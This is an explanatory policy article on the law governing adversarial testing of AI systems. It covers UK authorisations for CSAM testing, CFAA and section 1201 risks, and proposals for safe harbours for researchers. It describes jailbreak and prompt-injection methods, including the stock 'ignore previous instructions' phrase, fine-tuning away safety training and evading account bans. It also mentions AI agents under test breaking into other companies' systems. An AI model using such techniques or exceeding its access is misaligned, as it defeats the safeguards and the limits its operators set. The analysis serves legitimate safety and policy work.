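# Official permission for risky AI tests and supervised deployments

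## Which AI tests need permission, and what the law forbids now

Companies, governments and independent researchers test AI systems by trying to make them fail, misbehave or produce something they should refuse, so that someone can fix the faults before criminals exploit them. Most of these tests are legal, but some break the law, and others could hurt people who never agreed to take part. This raises the question of whether a public authority should permit such tests under supervision because of the harm they might prevent.

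A company that has built an image model may want to know, before release, whether a user could get child sexual abuse material (CSAM) out of it. The direct way to find out is to ask the model for such images in the words an offender would use. If the model refuses every time, no illegal image exists, though a prosecutor might still call the requests an attempt. If it complies even once, the company has deliberately made an illegal image. Creating or possessing such an image is a crime in the UK whether or not AI produced it, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet. In the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, says companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test for this, so they cannot tell when a safeguard fails or whether a repair has worked. A speaker in the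 House of Lords made the same point about public safety organisations that month, in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). Parliament has since given ministers a power to authorise testers.

According to the factsheet, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes CSAM, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The percentage increase in the factsheet implies that the charity identified 13 in 2024.

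### The terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in 2023, but it no longer is. Much of the reason for testing a new frontier model is that its developers can't predict everything it can do.

*Adversarial testing*, or red teaming, means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail, misbehave or produce forbidden output to find its weaknesses. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) defines it for AI as structured testing for flaws, typically in a controlled environment and with the developer's collaboration. Testers who work with the developer need much less permission than those who don't. The standard example, from *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, 2024), is a user who tells a chatbot to ignore its previous instructions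 and then asks for something prohibited, such as directions for making a bomb. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*.

*Safeguards-off testing* goes further by removing a model's filters or refusals, so that the tester can learn the most the model can do. A commercial chatbot usually filters each prompt, adds hidden instructions from the operator, runs the model, and filters the answer. The developer has normally also trained the model to refuse some requests. A tester might, for example, give the model hacking tools and set it against a practice network to see how well it could carry out attacks for someone who had removed its protections. Only the developer, someone working with the developer, or someone with a downloadable copy of the model can do this testing properly.

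A *supervised deployment* is a limited release to real users or in real settings, either monitored by a regulator or on terms the regulator has approved. Suppose a health regulator lets twenty clinics use a model to sort patients by urgency for six months, provided they report every error. The patients are then part of the test, whereas nobody is put in that position when a model attacks a practice network.

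### The barriers, and who can lift them

The lowest barrier is a company's terms of service. Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, worked from terms modelled on Google's, which forbid users to reverse engineer the service, interfere with it or build databases from its content. A company can close the account of a user who breaks such terms, or sue for breach of contract. It can also waive its terms at any time. Albert and her co-authors report that in a 2024 court filing, OpenAI accused the *New York Times* of having "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts that violated its terms of use. Siva Kumar and colleagues doubt that such terms improve security much, because determined attackers ignore them and researchers are the people most likely to obey them.

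Computer-misuse law is more serious, because it carries prison sentences. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), first enacted in 1984, bars people from obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". It separately bars sending code or commands that intentionally damage a computer. Courts have read the CFAA's term "protected computer" to cover practically anything connected to the internet. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to gain access to a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised, meaning without the consent of someone entitled to control it. As originally passed, the Act had no defence for good-faith research.

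Under both statutes, the owner of the system can make the test lawful by agreeing to it beforehand. Without that consent, only the legislature can make it lawful. The owner's consent covers only the owner's own machines, a limit that mattered in practice in 2026, when AI agents under test got into other companies' systems.

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, including software. A tester who defeats the encryption on a device to reach the model inside may therefore be liable even without copying anything. The copyright owner can consent to this, and Congress can amend the section. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress may also exempt particular kinds of work on the advice of the Copyright Office. In 2024, the Office recommended against an exemption for this kind of AI research. It is doubtful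 that talking a chatbot out of a refusal counts as breaking a lock at all.

These rules don't stop a developer from testing its own model on its own computers, because the developer wrote the terms, owns the machines and holds the copyright. Someone who downloads an open model and runs it at home is nearly as free, but must follow the model's licence.

Neither of them escapes the offences of making or possessing certain material. Section 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists the crimes for which ministers may provide testers with a defence, and the list doubles as a map of what a British tester of image or text models has to worry about. Besides indecent photographs of children (realistic fakes included), it covers:

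- possessing non-photographic prohibited images of children
- possessing extreme pornography, or pornographic images of strangulation
- creating a fake intimate image of an adult
- possessing a "paedophile manual", meaning advice or guidance about abusing children sexually
- publishing obscene material, or sending indecent messages over a public network

The same Act creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted for producing CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence had not come into force by late August 2026. The Home Office says it will not criminalise AI developers, because it targets offenders who optimise models for abuse. But on a plain reading of the Act, a tester who retrains a model to find out the worst it can produce has adapted it for producing CSAM, and the tester's motive is relevant only to the defences.

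US federal law is no more lenient. The possession statute, section 2252A of the criminal code, also covers computer-generated images that a viewer could not tell from photographs of a real child. It includes a defence for someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed or reported them. An automated test that sends thousands of prompts to a weak model could exceed that limit within minutes.

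No company can waive these offences, because they protect other people. The images often show real children. For example, the Internet Watch Foundation found a single web page with links to models built on the likenesses of 128 named victims of abuse. Only the legislature, or an official it has empowered, can give permission.

The last barrier is secrecy law on weapons. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, data about the design of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. A tester without a security clearance who gets a model to produce an accurate design detail may therefore hold a state secret, and she cannot check whether it is accurate without access to the real secrets. It is unsettled how far the rule covers information that private citizens work out for themselves. The government dropped the best-known case on this question, against *The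 Progressive* magazine, in 1979. The Department of Energy can clear people or declassify information, but the model's developer cannot. For cruder weapons, a British tester has to consider section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000, which makes it an offence to record or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, unless the person has a reasonable excuse. Safety testing might well count as one, but the tester would be relying on a court to agree.

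### How the hacking question has changed since 2020

Scholars of AI testing have studied the CFAA more than any of the other laws, and their conclusions have changed as the case law and AI systems have changed.

In 2020 the main difficulty was that American courts disagreed about what it means to exceed authorised access. Four federal appeals courts, whose territory includes Texas, Illinois and Massachusetts, held that a user with permission to use a system can still break the law by using it for an improper purpose, which usually meant breaching a policy or terms of service. Three others, covering New York and California among other states, held that the user broke the law only by getting round a technical barrier. Siva Kumar and colleagues assessed eight kinds of attack by a hypothetical paying customer of an image-recognition service under both readings.

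Doctoring an input so that the system misread it was lawful on either reading. Researchers had done this by adding noise to X-rays, so that abnormal scans passed as normal. Other researchers had copied models from commercial services for less than $3 by sending them well-chosen queries. Copying a model this way, or inferring what was in its private training data, was lawful on the narrow reading and possibly criminal on the broad one, so for a good part of the research field the risk of prosecution depended on location. Corrupting the training data, or forcing the model to do a job it wasn't built for, looked like "damage" under the separate provision wherever it happened. Exploiting bugs in the underlying software was ordinary hacking.

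They predicted that the Supreme Court would take the narrow view in a pending case, *Van Buren v. United States*, and in 2021 it did. The Court held that a police officer who took money to search a police database had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even for a bad reason. Under the Court's "gates up or down" test, a person either may enter a part of the system or may not. But a footnote left open whether a contract can close a gate or only a technical barrier can.

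A second change came in May 2022, when the Justice Department issued a policy that federal attorneys "should decline prosecution" where the evidence shows good-faith security research (quoted in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, 2023).

In 2020 most attacks were statistical tricks on classifiers, but by 2024 the typical attack was a paragraph of English typed into a chatbot. Albert and colleagues found that *Van Buren* is hard to apply to this kind of attack. A tester with no right to use the system at all breaks the law by accessing it, even with good intentions, because the only intent the statute requires is the intent to get in. The hard case is the ordinary account holder who talks the model into revealing, say, its private training data, because it is unclear whether she has entered another "area" of the computer.

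Some passages in *Van Buren* treat exceeding access as a kind of physical entry. On that view she is not liable, because she tricked the model into revealing information while staying at the prompt box, where she was allowed to be. Other passages describe the wrong as obtaining information from areas that are off limits, and on that view getting past a content filter might be enough for liability. Albert and colleagues think there is a reasonable case for liability, though not a conclusive one. She is less likely to be liable under the damage provision, since courts have generally held that a leak of information is not damage, though an attack that degrades the service for other users probably is. Albert and colleagues also raise the defence that a law against typing a plain English sentence would have trouble surviving the First Amendment, but they found little case law to support it.

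Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that some forms of prompt injection may violate federal law. *Ignore Prior Instructions*, an article in the *Cornell Policy Review*, covers indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants hostile text on a web page or in an email for someone else's AI system to read. It concludes that, on a strict reading of *Van Buren*, the attack can succeed without anyone exceeding their authorized access. If both are right, the CFAA may apply to an honest tester who types a hostile prompt into a chatbot but not to a criminal who hides one on a website.

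An outside tester who has an account and only breaks the terms of service therefore faces less legal risk than in 2020. Her legal position is unclear if she gets around a filter, and most adversarial testing of chatbots consists of doing that.

### Forms of permission

Permission to test can take at least six forms. The table runs roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Form | Who gives it | Whom it binds | Who can still act against the tester |
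|---|---|---|---|
| Promise not to sue | The company that owns the system | That company | Prosecutors, other companies, injured third parties |
| Prosecutor's policy | A prosecuting authority | Its own lawyers, until it changes the policy | Other prosecutors, and anyone with a civil claim |
| Safe harbour (protection for anyone who meets published conditions) | A company or a legislature | The company alone, or everyone within the law's reach | Whoever falls outside its terms |
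| Statutory defence | A legislature | The criminal courts | Police and prosecutors, who may still investigate and charge |
| Individual authorisation | A minister or regulator with a power under an Act | Courts and prosecutors, for the named person and act | Foreign authorities, and the authoriser if the tester breaks a condition |
| Time-limited waiver | A regulator | The regulator, for the rules and period it names | Usually criminal prosecutors and injured third parties |

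A company's promise not to sue protects testers more if it also authorises the test in advance. Lack of authorisation is part of the offence under the CFAA, so authorising the test removes the offence, for prosecutors as well as for the company. If the company only promises not to sue, the test can still be an offence. Professional penetration testers know this and agree written rules of engagement before they start. AI testers seem to have been slow to do the same. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 99 papers on AI red teams and found none that described a pre-engagement stage, which is when such rules are normally agreed.

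The Justice Department's policy is the leading example of permission from prosecutors. It does not bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing under the CFAA if they have lost at least $5,000, and Albert and colleagues point out that the department could change it at any time. They would rather have safe harbours from companies, followed by a change in the statute.

The new British offence on image generators has a statutory defence for people who acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and others for the security services and for staff of Ofcom, the communications regulator. In each case the defendant has to prove that the defence applies. A large company with good lawyers might accept that risk, but a junior engineer deciding whether to run a test might not, because she could be on trial for a child sex offence before anyone considers her reasons. An individual authorisation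 settles the tester's legal position before the test begins. Under the new British power, ministers name the tester, and regulations then give that person a defence. The drawbacks are that somebody has to apply, and that the minister can attach conditions or withdraw the permission.

The waiver comes last because it permits the most. It can let a product reach the public while some rules are suspended, whereas the other forms mostly excuse acts in a laboratory. However, it binds rather few parties. The EU's AI Act provides for schemes in which authorities agree not to fine a company that follows an approved plan in good faith, but the company must still pay for any damage it does to third parties.

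### Permission and duty

Permission to test is separate from a duty to test, and a legislature can create either without the other. The British scheme only gives permission. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* described it as allowing technology firms and child-safety charities to test models before release, and the power itself does not require any firm to apply.

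Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. In the United States, the pressure to test is weaker. At a session of the RSAC 2026 security conference covered in TechTarget's *What to know about red team testing and the law*, the lawyer Scott Giordano called red teaming "rapidly becoming a legal standard", and Joey Melo of the security firm CrowdStrike predicted that regulators and insurers would increasingly demand it. These are forecasts by people who sell legal advice and testing, and they don't bind courts. They are more convincing on the practical point that a company that cannot show records of its tests after an accident will look careless.

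Those records create another problem when the test itself is illegal. Kip Boyle, a security consultant on the same panel, warned that opponents in a lawsuit may be able to obtain test reports. A developer that tests for CSAM without permission and keeps proper notes has documented its own offence, but if it doesn't test, it has nothing to show a regulator. Article 55 contains no exemption from national criminal law, so a developer that read it as requiring such a test would have to seek permission in each country where it planned to run one.

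## Protecting every good-faith researcher without prior approval

The most permissive proposal is to protect anyone who tests an AI system in good faith and follows published rules, without making them apply first. The idea comes from computer security, where many companies promise not to sue hackers who report flaws to them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) sets out the fullest version for AI. It appeared alongside an open letter to AI companies.

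### The case for letting anyone test

A popular chatbot's users far outnumber any safety team and speak more languages. A small team could easily miss some of the flaws that Longpre and colleagues list. GPT-4, for instance, would answer forbidden requests written in a language that was rare in its training data. Other researchers found that customers could undo a model's safety training by using the developer's own service to fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples).

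Reid Southen, an artist and one of the 23 authors, reported with the AI critic Gary Marcus that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". The company banned him and the new accounts he opened to finish the work, and kept his subscription fees. A company that chose its own testers would have been very unlikely to choose him.

The main argument against gatekeepers is that a company can leave out the people most likely to embarrass it. Several companies run programmes that give selected researchers access to their models, but Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helps an applicant, and that others may never get an answer. Some terms of use also discourage criticism directly. In its terms, Midjourney warned users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect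 that money from You". Meta's licence for Llama 2 ended a user's rights if she used the model's output in intellectual property litigation.

Researchers also need their accounts for other work, so they tend to avoid tests that might lose them access. According to the paper, some choose mild attacks over dangerous ones, or study text when images would be more revealing. In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, several of its authors argue that the risk of losing access discourages honest testers from studying the weaknesses that attackers exploit.

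The evidence for these effects is weaker than the evidence that outsiders find flaws. It comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. The authors know of account suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withhold most details to protect the researchers' anonymity. They acknowledge that their sample leaves out anyone who was deterred from testing altogether. This evidence therefore can't be used to estimate how many useful tests never happened.

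The argument is also about released products, since a safe harbour gives outsiders no way to run safeguards-off tests of a closed model.

### What each side would promise

Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two commitments. One, the *legal safe harbour*, is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. The company would give up claims under section 1201 for bypassing its technical protections, waive any terms of service that forbid the research, and declare the research "authorized" under the CFAA. If someone else took a researcher to court, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

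The paper describes this as protection from civil liability only. That probably understates the protection under the CFAA, because the owner's advance authorisation should also make prosecution harder.

Under the *technical safe harbour*, a company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts engaged in good-faith research, and would not restrict research because the results might hurt the company. It would arrange independent review of applications for research access, hear appeals against suspensions, and restore accounts it had suspended wrongly. Without the technical safe harbour, the first commitment would be of little use, since researchers without accounts could not test the company's systems.

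In return, researchers would test only systems the company had put in scope. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for longer if publishing them would break the law. They would have to avoid disrupting the service, destroying data or invading anyone's privacy. A researcher who came across other people's data would have to stop, report it and delete her copies.

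The technical safe harbour is difficult to provide without some kind of prior approval. A company's monitoring software can detect that an account is sending hundreds of requests for malware, but not why. "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" suggests that universities and non-profits could vet researchers and give them access under the institution's own keys, so that the company could trace misuse back to the institution. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. Alternatively, researchers could register their aims beforehand, and independent reviewers could hear appeals from anyone the company suspended. Under either arrangement, researchers still need to be vetted or to register before testing, but the company no longer controls access alone. The paper acknowledges that vetting through institutions would fail if companies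 worked with only a few partners or shut out the more critical ones.

### How companies have responded

In early 2024 Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. None offered a full legal safe harbour for research beyond conventional security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta protected work on security flaws such as unauthorised access to accounts, but Anthropic and Meta reserved "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Only OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed much about how they enforced their rules, and only Google and Inflection gave users any explanation when they blocked a request. Longpre and colleagues found no appeals process at Google, Anthropic, Meta or Cohere.

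Before the paper was published, OpenAI read a draft and extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the authors thought the scope remained unclear. Cohere's policy already allowed deliberate attacks on its models if the tester immediately reported any forbidden output, but made no explicit legal promise.

In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs flaw-reporting programmes for other organisations, offered its customers a standard text to adopt. It is called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, an organisation that adopts it agrees to:

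- treat good-faith AI research as authorised
- refrain from legal action
- make limited exceptions to restrictive terms of service
- support the researcher if someone else brings a claim over authorised work

This is close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal. The announced commitments do not mention account suspensions, so the technical half is missing. The announcement also named no adopters, and a standard text protects researchers only against companies that adopt it.

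The framework covers only AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls, and many AI products have more than one owner. A retailer that adopts the framework and runs a customer-service chatbot on a model rented from a developer can authorise attacks on its own website and on the instructions it gives the chatbot. But the hostile prompts run on the developer's computers, and the developer may have promised researchers nothing. HackerOne raised the reverse case, in which the developer welcomes testing but the businesses that run copies of its system do not, in a submission cited in the U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024).

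### What American officials have decided

The Justice Department's 2022 policy is to decline Computer Fraud and Abuse Act cases against good-faith security researchers, whether or not the company under test approved the work. To qualify, a researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, design the work to avoid harm, and use what she learns primarily to promote security or safety.

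The word "security" may exclude some AI testers. Someone who shows that a hiring model marks down women has found a serious flaw, but perhaps not a security flaw. Longpre and colleagues broaden the definition to cover any behaviour that a company's usage policy normally forbids, which goes further than the department's wording. After the Copyright Office's 2024 decision, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy said the department was exploring protection under the CFAA for people who disclose AI flaws.

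That decision began when Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption from section 1201 to study bias in generative AI. A group of academics and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security research, asked the Office to widen the exemption to "trustworthiness" research, covering discrimination, copyright infringement and harmful output in general. The bodies that license DVD and Blu-ray encryption objected that "trustworthiness" put no limit on the exemption.

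Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights and head of the Copyright Office, recommended refusing the exemption. Levy reported in *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* that the Library of Congress accepted her recommendation. Perlmutter agreed that the research was valuable and probably didn't infringe copyright, but she doubted that the researchers' methods broke section 1201 in the first place.

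| Barrier | How researchers get past it | Why the Office thought section 1201 did not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Account requirements | Opening a new account after a ban, or using a valid one in breach of the terms | Most district courts have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention |
| Limits on how fast a user can send requests | Waiting longer between requests, or switching internet addresses | The limits do not control access to a copyrighted work, and waiting is closer to obeying them than to evading them |
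| Filters, hidden instructions and safety training | Hostile prompts, or fine-tuning | Countless ordinary prompts get through, and the system appears to handle a hostile prompt like any other |

Perlmutter added that she was not approving of any of this conduct. Breaking into an account system through a back door, for example, could still violate the section.

Her other reason was that an exemption would not solve the researchers' problem, which is that companies that control closed services can ban whomever they like. She quoted Longpre and colleagues against the petitioners, because their own paper says that legal safe harbours don't prevent suspensions. The examples in the record supported her. Southen had finished his project despite the bans. A team that tested hostile prompts on chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google reported no trouble, and said it cut back its tests of Ernie,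 the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot, because of rate limits and the risk of suspension. Nobody had identified a project that fear of section 1201 had stopped. Perlmutter also worried that an exemption would imply that everyone outside it was breaking the law.

She also had doubts about the principle. Past exemptions were for people working on devices or copies they had lawfully acquired, but this one would mostly have covered tests on other people's servers. If she had needed to decide that question, she would have weighed the risk of abuse and the cost to companies of running large numbers of unwanted requests.

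The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that the Office consults, supported an exemption. It agreed with Perlmutter about accounts and rate limits. But unlike her, it thought that using a hostile prompt to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions counted as circumvention, and it gave more weight to academics' statements that the law deterred them. A court could side with either agency on this use of hostile prompts, the technique that chatbot testers rely on most.

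The Center for Cybersecurity Policy called the Office's reasoning good news, because a researcher who receives a legal threat over a hostile prompt can now cite it in her defence. It also pointed out that the Office had clarified the law without granting an exemption. Breaking encryption to study an AI system for reasons other than security probably remains illegal.

The next opportunity is the 2027 round. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) groups requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, but does not specify whether any of them covers AI research. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence and opponents have until 22 February 2027, with replies due a month later. The existing exemption for security research looks safe because the Office intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing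 medical devices. Anyone who again requests an exemption for AI research would benefit from an example of a project that someone dropped because of section 1201, which the 2024 petitioners lacked.

### Defences in hacking law

A statutory defence would not depend on a company's goodwill or a prosecutor's policy. Portugal enacted one in December 2025, when Decree-Law 125/2025 added an article to its cybercrime law. It protects a person who gets into a system without permission if her only purpose is to find vulnerabilities that she did not create and to improve security by reporting them. She may not profit beyond her normal professional pay or do more than the search requires. She must immediately report what she finds to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and delete any data within ten days of the vulnerability being fixed. She may not use malware, phishing, password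 theft, social engineering or attacks that overload a service.

Britain is considering legal protection for security researchers but has not enacted it. Security companies have campaigned for years for a defence to the Computer Misuse Act. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in a speech that the government was looking at creating one for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, provided they meet certain safeguards. Until the law changes, a researcher who relied on that speech would still be exposed to prosecution.

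Portugal's article suits conventional hacking better than AI testing. A security hole that exposes a password file is plainly a vulnerability, but it is less clear whether the term covers a chatbot's willingness to explain bomb-making. It is also unclear whether persuading the chatbot to do so would count as social engineering, which normally means tricking people. AI testers may need a law that defines which flaws count as vulnerabilities as well as what conduct it protects.

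### Judging good faith afterwards

Good faith is partly a state of mind, and a researcher and a criminal can type the same words into a chatbot. Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour should depend on what people do, which a court can check afterwards: whether they stayed in scope, reported the flaw and protected other people's data. Anyone who didn't would lose the protection, so in their view malicious users would gain nothing. Portugal's list of conditions gives this reply some support, because it makes good faith depend in large part on acts that a court can examine.

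The reply is convincing where the possible harm is small or easy to repair, but much less so where the test produces something dangerous. If a tester gets a chatbot to produce insults and publishes them too early, a court can deal with that later. But if a tester obtains workable instructions for making a pathogen, a ruling two years later that she broke the disclosure rules won't retrieve them.

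The argument is also less convincing for the technical safe harbour than for the legal one. If a company stopped suspending anyone who claimed to be a researcher, attackers would soon make the same claim, which is presumably why the authors fall back on vetting and registration. They believe that the benefits of wider testing outweigh the risk of misuse, but concede that others may disagree and that the trade-off needs more empirical study.

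Judging conduct afterwards is hard on honest testers too. Longpre and colleagues rightly object to companies having the final say on who acted in good faith, but a judge may then have to decide. A graduate student might reasonably choose a duller project over one they could have to defend in court, even if they expected to win.

Another weakness, exposed by the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, is that a company can make promises only for itself. Supporters can answer that the researcher's duties already confine her to systems in scope, and that the company would speak up for her if someone else sued. That helps, but the specific commitments in the 2024 proposal do not include paying her legal costs or compensating anyone she harms.

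The proponents largely concede the point on serious content offences. Longpre and colleagues make their protections conditional on obeying the law. They recommend that governments issue clear guidelines and, where appropriate, create safe harbours for testing whether models produce illegal content. They think a statement of prosecution policy might be enough, but a guarantee may need a statute. They don't say who should qualify. If everyone did, any offender caught with AI-generated abuse images could try claiming that he had been testing the model, so a legislature would have good reason to find out who is running this kind of test before they start.

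## Authorising named testers to do what would otherwise be a crime

Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets a British minister authorise a particular person or organisation to test whether a technology will produce CSAM or certain other illegal material. It is meant to give authorised testers a defence if they make an illegal image in the course of the work, while leaving the law unchanged for everyone else.

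An earlier version of the bill covered only tests of image generators for child abuse, carried out by the Secretary of State or by someone specified in regulations. The government replaced it in November 2025. Hanson (2025), the Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the new version would also cover advice on grooming, extreme pornography, and intimate images of adults made without their consent. Under the new version, regulations no longer had to name the tester.

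### How section 111 works

A tester needs two separate decisions from the minister. The minister must make regulations (detailed laws that an Act allows a minister to write) setting out the defence, and must also authorise the tester. Without the regulations, a letter of authorisation would give her no defence in court.

The defence can cover only "technology testing activities", which the Act defines by their purpose. The tester must be doing one of two things:

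- investigating whether a technology may have been made or adapted for creating prohibited material, or for making it easier to create
- testing whether a technology may be used in that way

A charity examining a model that offenders trade among themselves would be doing the first, while a developer that tries, before release, to make its new image model produce abuse images would be doing the second. The definition also covers anything people do "in connection with" the testing, which should protect the engineer who stores the results and the colleague who grades them.

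"Prohibited material" means anything that could be the subject of one of the offences listed in section 112, including text as well as images. The list contains the new offence on image generators, so on a plain reading a tester would also be allowed to check whether a coding assistant will help someone build such a generator.

The law is less clear about what an authorised tester may do with the results. Suppose a developer sends 10,000 prompts to a model and 40 of them produce illegal images. Testing the model again after a repair clearly falls within the definition, but keeping the 40 images to train a filter may not, because that is different from finding out what a technology can create. According to the UK government's memorandum on the amendments, the earlier clause expressly covered "the retention of information" in connection with tests, but section 111 does not mention retention.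 The words "in connection with" may be broad enough to cover it, but a cautious company would want the regulations or its authorisation to settle the point.

The regulations may also set out how authorisations work. Ministers can attach conditions, either in the regulations or case by case, and can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. They can punish breaches of conditions, including by creating new criminal offences punishable by at most a fine. They can also charge fees to recover their costs, which the Home Office says would come from authorising and monitoring testers.

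All of these powers are optional. Hanson promised "rigorous oversight and strict mandatory operational safeguards" in the Lords debate, according to Parallel Parliament's record, but section 111 would allow a minister to authorise a tester without any conditions. The safeguards depend on regulations that ministers have yet to write.

The regulations must also settle what happens to a tester who breaks a condition. Suppose a company must delete its outputs within a day, and an engineer leaves a batch on a server over a weekend. If the defence covers only testers who meet their conditions, she has no defence to possessing indecent images of children. If it still applies after a breach, she faces a fine at most. Section 111 allows either rule. The Home Office may be leaning towards the fine, since the memorandum describes it as a sanction for "authorised, but non-compliant, testers". A fine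 seems about right for the forgotten batch, but far too lenient for an employee who copied the images and took them home.

Section 111 doesn't set out who is fit to be a tester, how quickly the minister must decide, or whether a rejected applicant can appeal. Parliament was more careful elsewhere in the same part of the Act. Some registered sex offenders will need police permission to apply for a passport in a new name, and section 125 entitles them to a decision within four weeks, written reasons for a refusal, and a right of appeal. The regulations could give testers similar rights, but the Act doesn't require them to.

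### The offences a tester could commit

The list in section 112 is long because a single test can involve several offences. The table shows which offences could arise at each step of a tester's work under the law of England and Wales.

| What the tester does | Offence that might apply | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a fake nude image of a real adult | Requesting the creation of a purported intimate image | Sexual Offences Act 2003, section 66F |
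| Gets a realistic sexual image of a child | Making an indecent photograph of a child | Protection of Children Act 1978, section 1 |
| Saves the image | Possessing an indecent photograph of a child | Criminal Justice Act 1988, section 160 |
| Saves a cartoon version | Possessing a prohibited image of a child | Coroners and Justice Act 2009, section 62 |
| Sends the results to a colleague over a public network | Sending an indecent message | Communications Act 2003, section 127 |
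| Saves a chatbot's advice on abusing a child | Possessing a paedophile manual | Serious Crime Act 2015, section 69 |
| Retrains the model to find the worst it can do | Making or adapting an image generator for abuse | Sexual Offences Act 2003, section 46A, which section 72 of the new Act will insert |

Scotland and Northern Ireland have separate lists. Ministers must consult the Scottish Ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice before making regulations on matters that the devolved legislatures control. Hanson told the Lords that both wanted the defence to apply in their jurisdictions. Sections 111 and 112 do not require ministers to consult anyone else, such as charities, victims or AI companies.

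The defence covers only the listed offences, which do not include computer misuse. An authorisation also does not override a company's terms of service. A charity testing someone else's chatbot could therefore be safe from prosecution over the images but still face a dispute about how it obtained them.

Ministers can change the list by regulations. The Home Office says it needs this power to keep up with changes in the law on prohibited images, especially as the Scottish Parliament and the Northern Ireland Assembly can create or repeal their own offences. But section 112 lets a minister change the meaning of "relevant offence" and does not restrict which kinds of offence may go on the list, so the power is not limited to that purpose.

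### What is in force

Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026, allowing ministers to make regulations, but a tester has no defence until they do. As of autumn 2026, no regulations, consultation or authorisation appears to have followed. A company that made CSAM during a test would therefore be in much the same legal position as before the Act.

Section 72, which creates the new image-generator offence for England and Wales, has its own commencement timetable and was still not in force in the UK government's copy of the Act dated 25 August 2026.

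The Act does not require section 72 and the testing regulations to come into force together. If section 72 came first, a tester who had retrained a model would have to rely on the crime-prevention defence in the offence itself. A director or manager who consented to a company's offence under the section would also commit it. A British company could not avoid the problem by running the test abroad, because the offence covers what British companies do in other countries. The UK government's factsheet presents the testing defence as the way for suitable organisations to possess these generators, which suggests that ministers intend the offence and the defence to work together.

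The Internet Watch Foundation has already met the problem that the defence should solve. Its *IWF Response to DSIT Consultation* (2026), written in May, describes finding chatbot pages on the open web that displayed images of confirmed abuse victims. The charity's analysts could not test whether the chatbots had generated the images, because that was beyond its legal remit. This is better evidence of a need for permission than general statements about legal risk, because a body with long experience of handling this material had found a suspicious product and had to stop investigating.

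### Why Parliament does not vote on each tester

Parliament must approve the regulations before they take effect. Under the *affirmative procedure*, a minister lays a draft before both Houses, and each has to vote for it. The Home Office accepted that this procedure was appropriate for regulations that provide a defence to child sexual abuse offences and may create new crimes. The procedure also applies when a minister changes the list of offences, because that amends part of an Act.

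Individual authorisations need no vote in Parliament. The Home Office's main argument in the memorandum is that the Act establishes that some people may do this testing, leaving ministers to decide who does it and on what terms. It expects the testers to change over time, and says a slow process could leave periods when nobody could test a dangerous new tool. It also expects the conditions to be technical, and describes choosing a tester as "essentially a contractual or regulatory process".

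Deciding applications without a parliamentary vote is reasonable up to a point. Parliament doesn't vote on each laboratory that wants a licence to hold illegal drugs for research, and MPs are not well placed to judge whether a company's servers are secure. A vote could also start a public argument about whether a well-known company should be allowed to make abuse images, and that alone would deter some companies from applying.

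The reasons for avoiding a vote do not justify secrecy. Ministers could publish the names of authorised testers, or at least report how many there are and how many have broken their conditions. Publishing names might attract hackers looking for the material, but the list could leave out where it is kept. Sections 111 and 112 require neither a list nor a report, so Parliament could approve the scheme and never learn who was using it.

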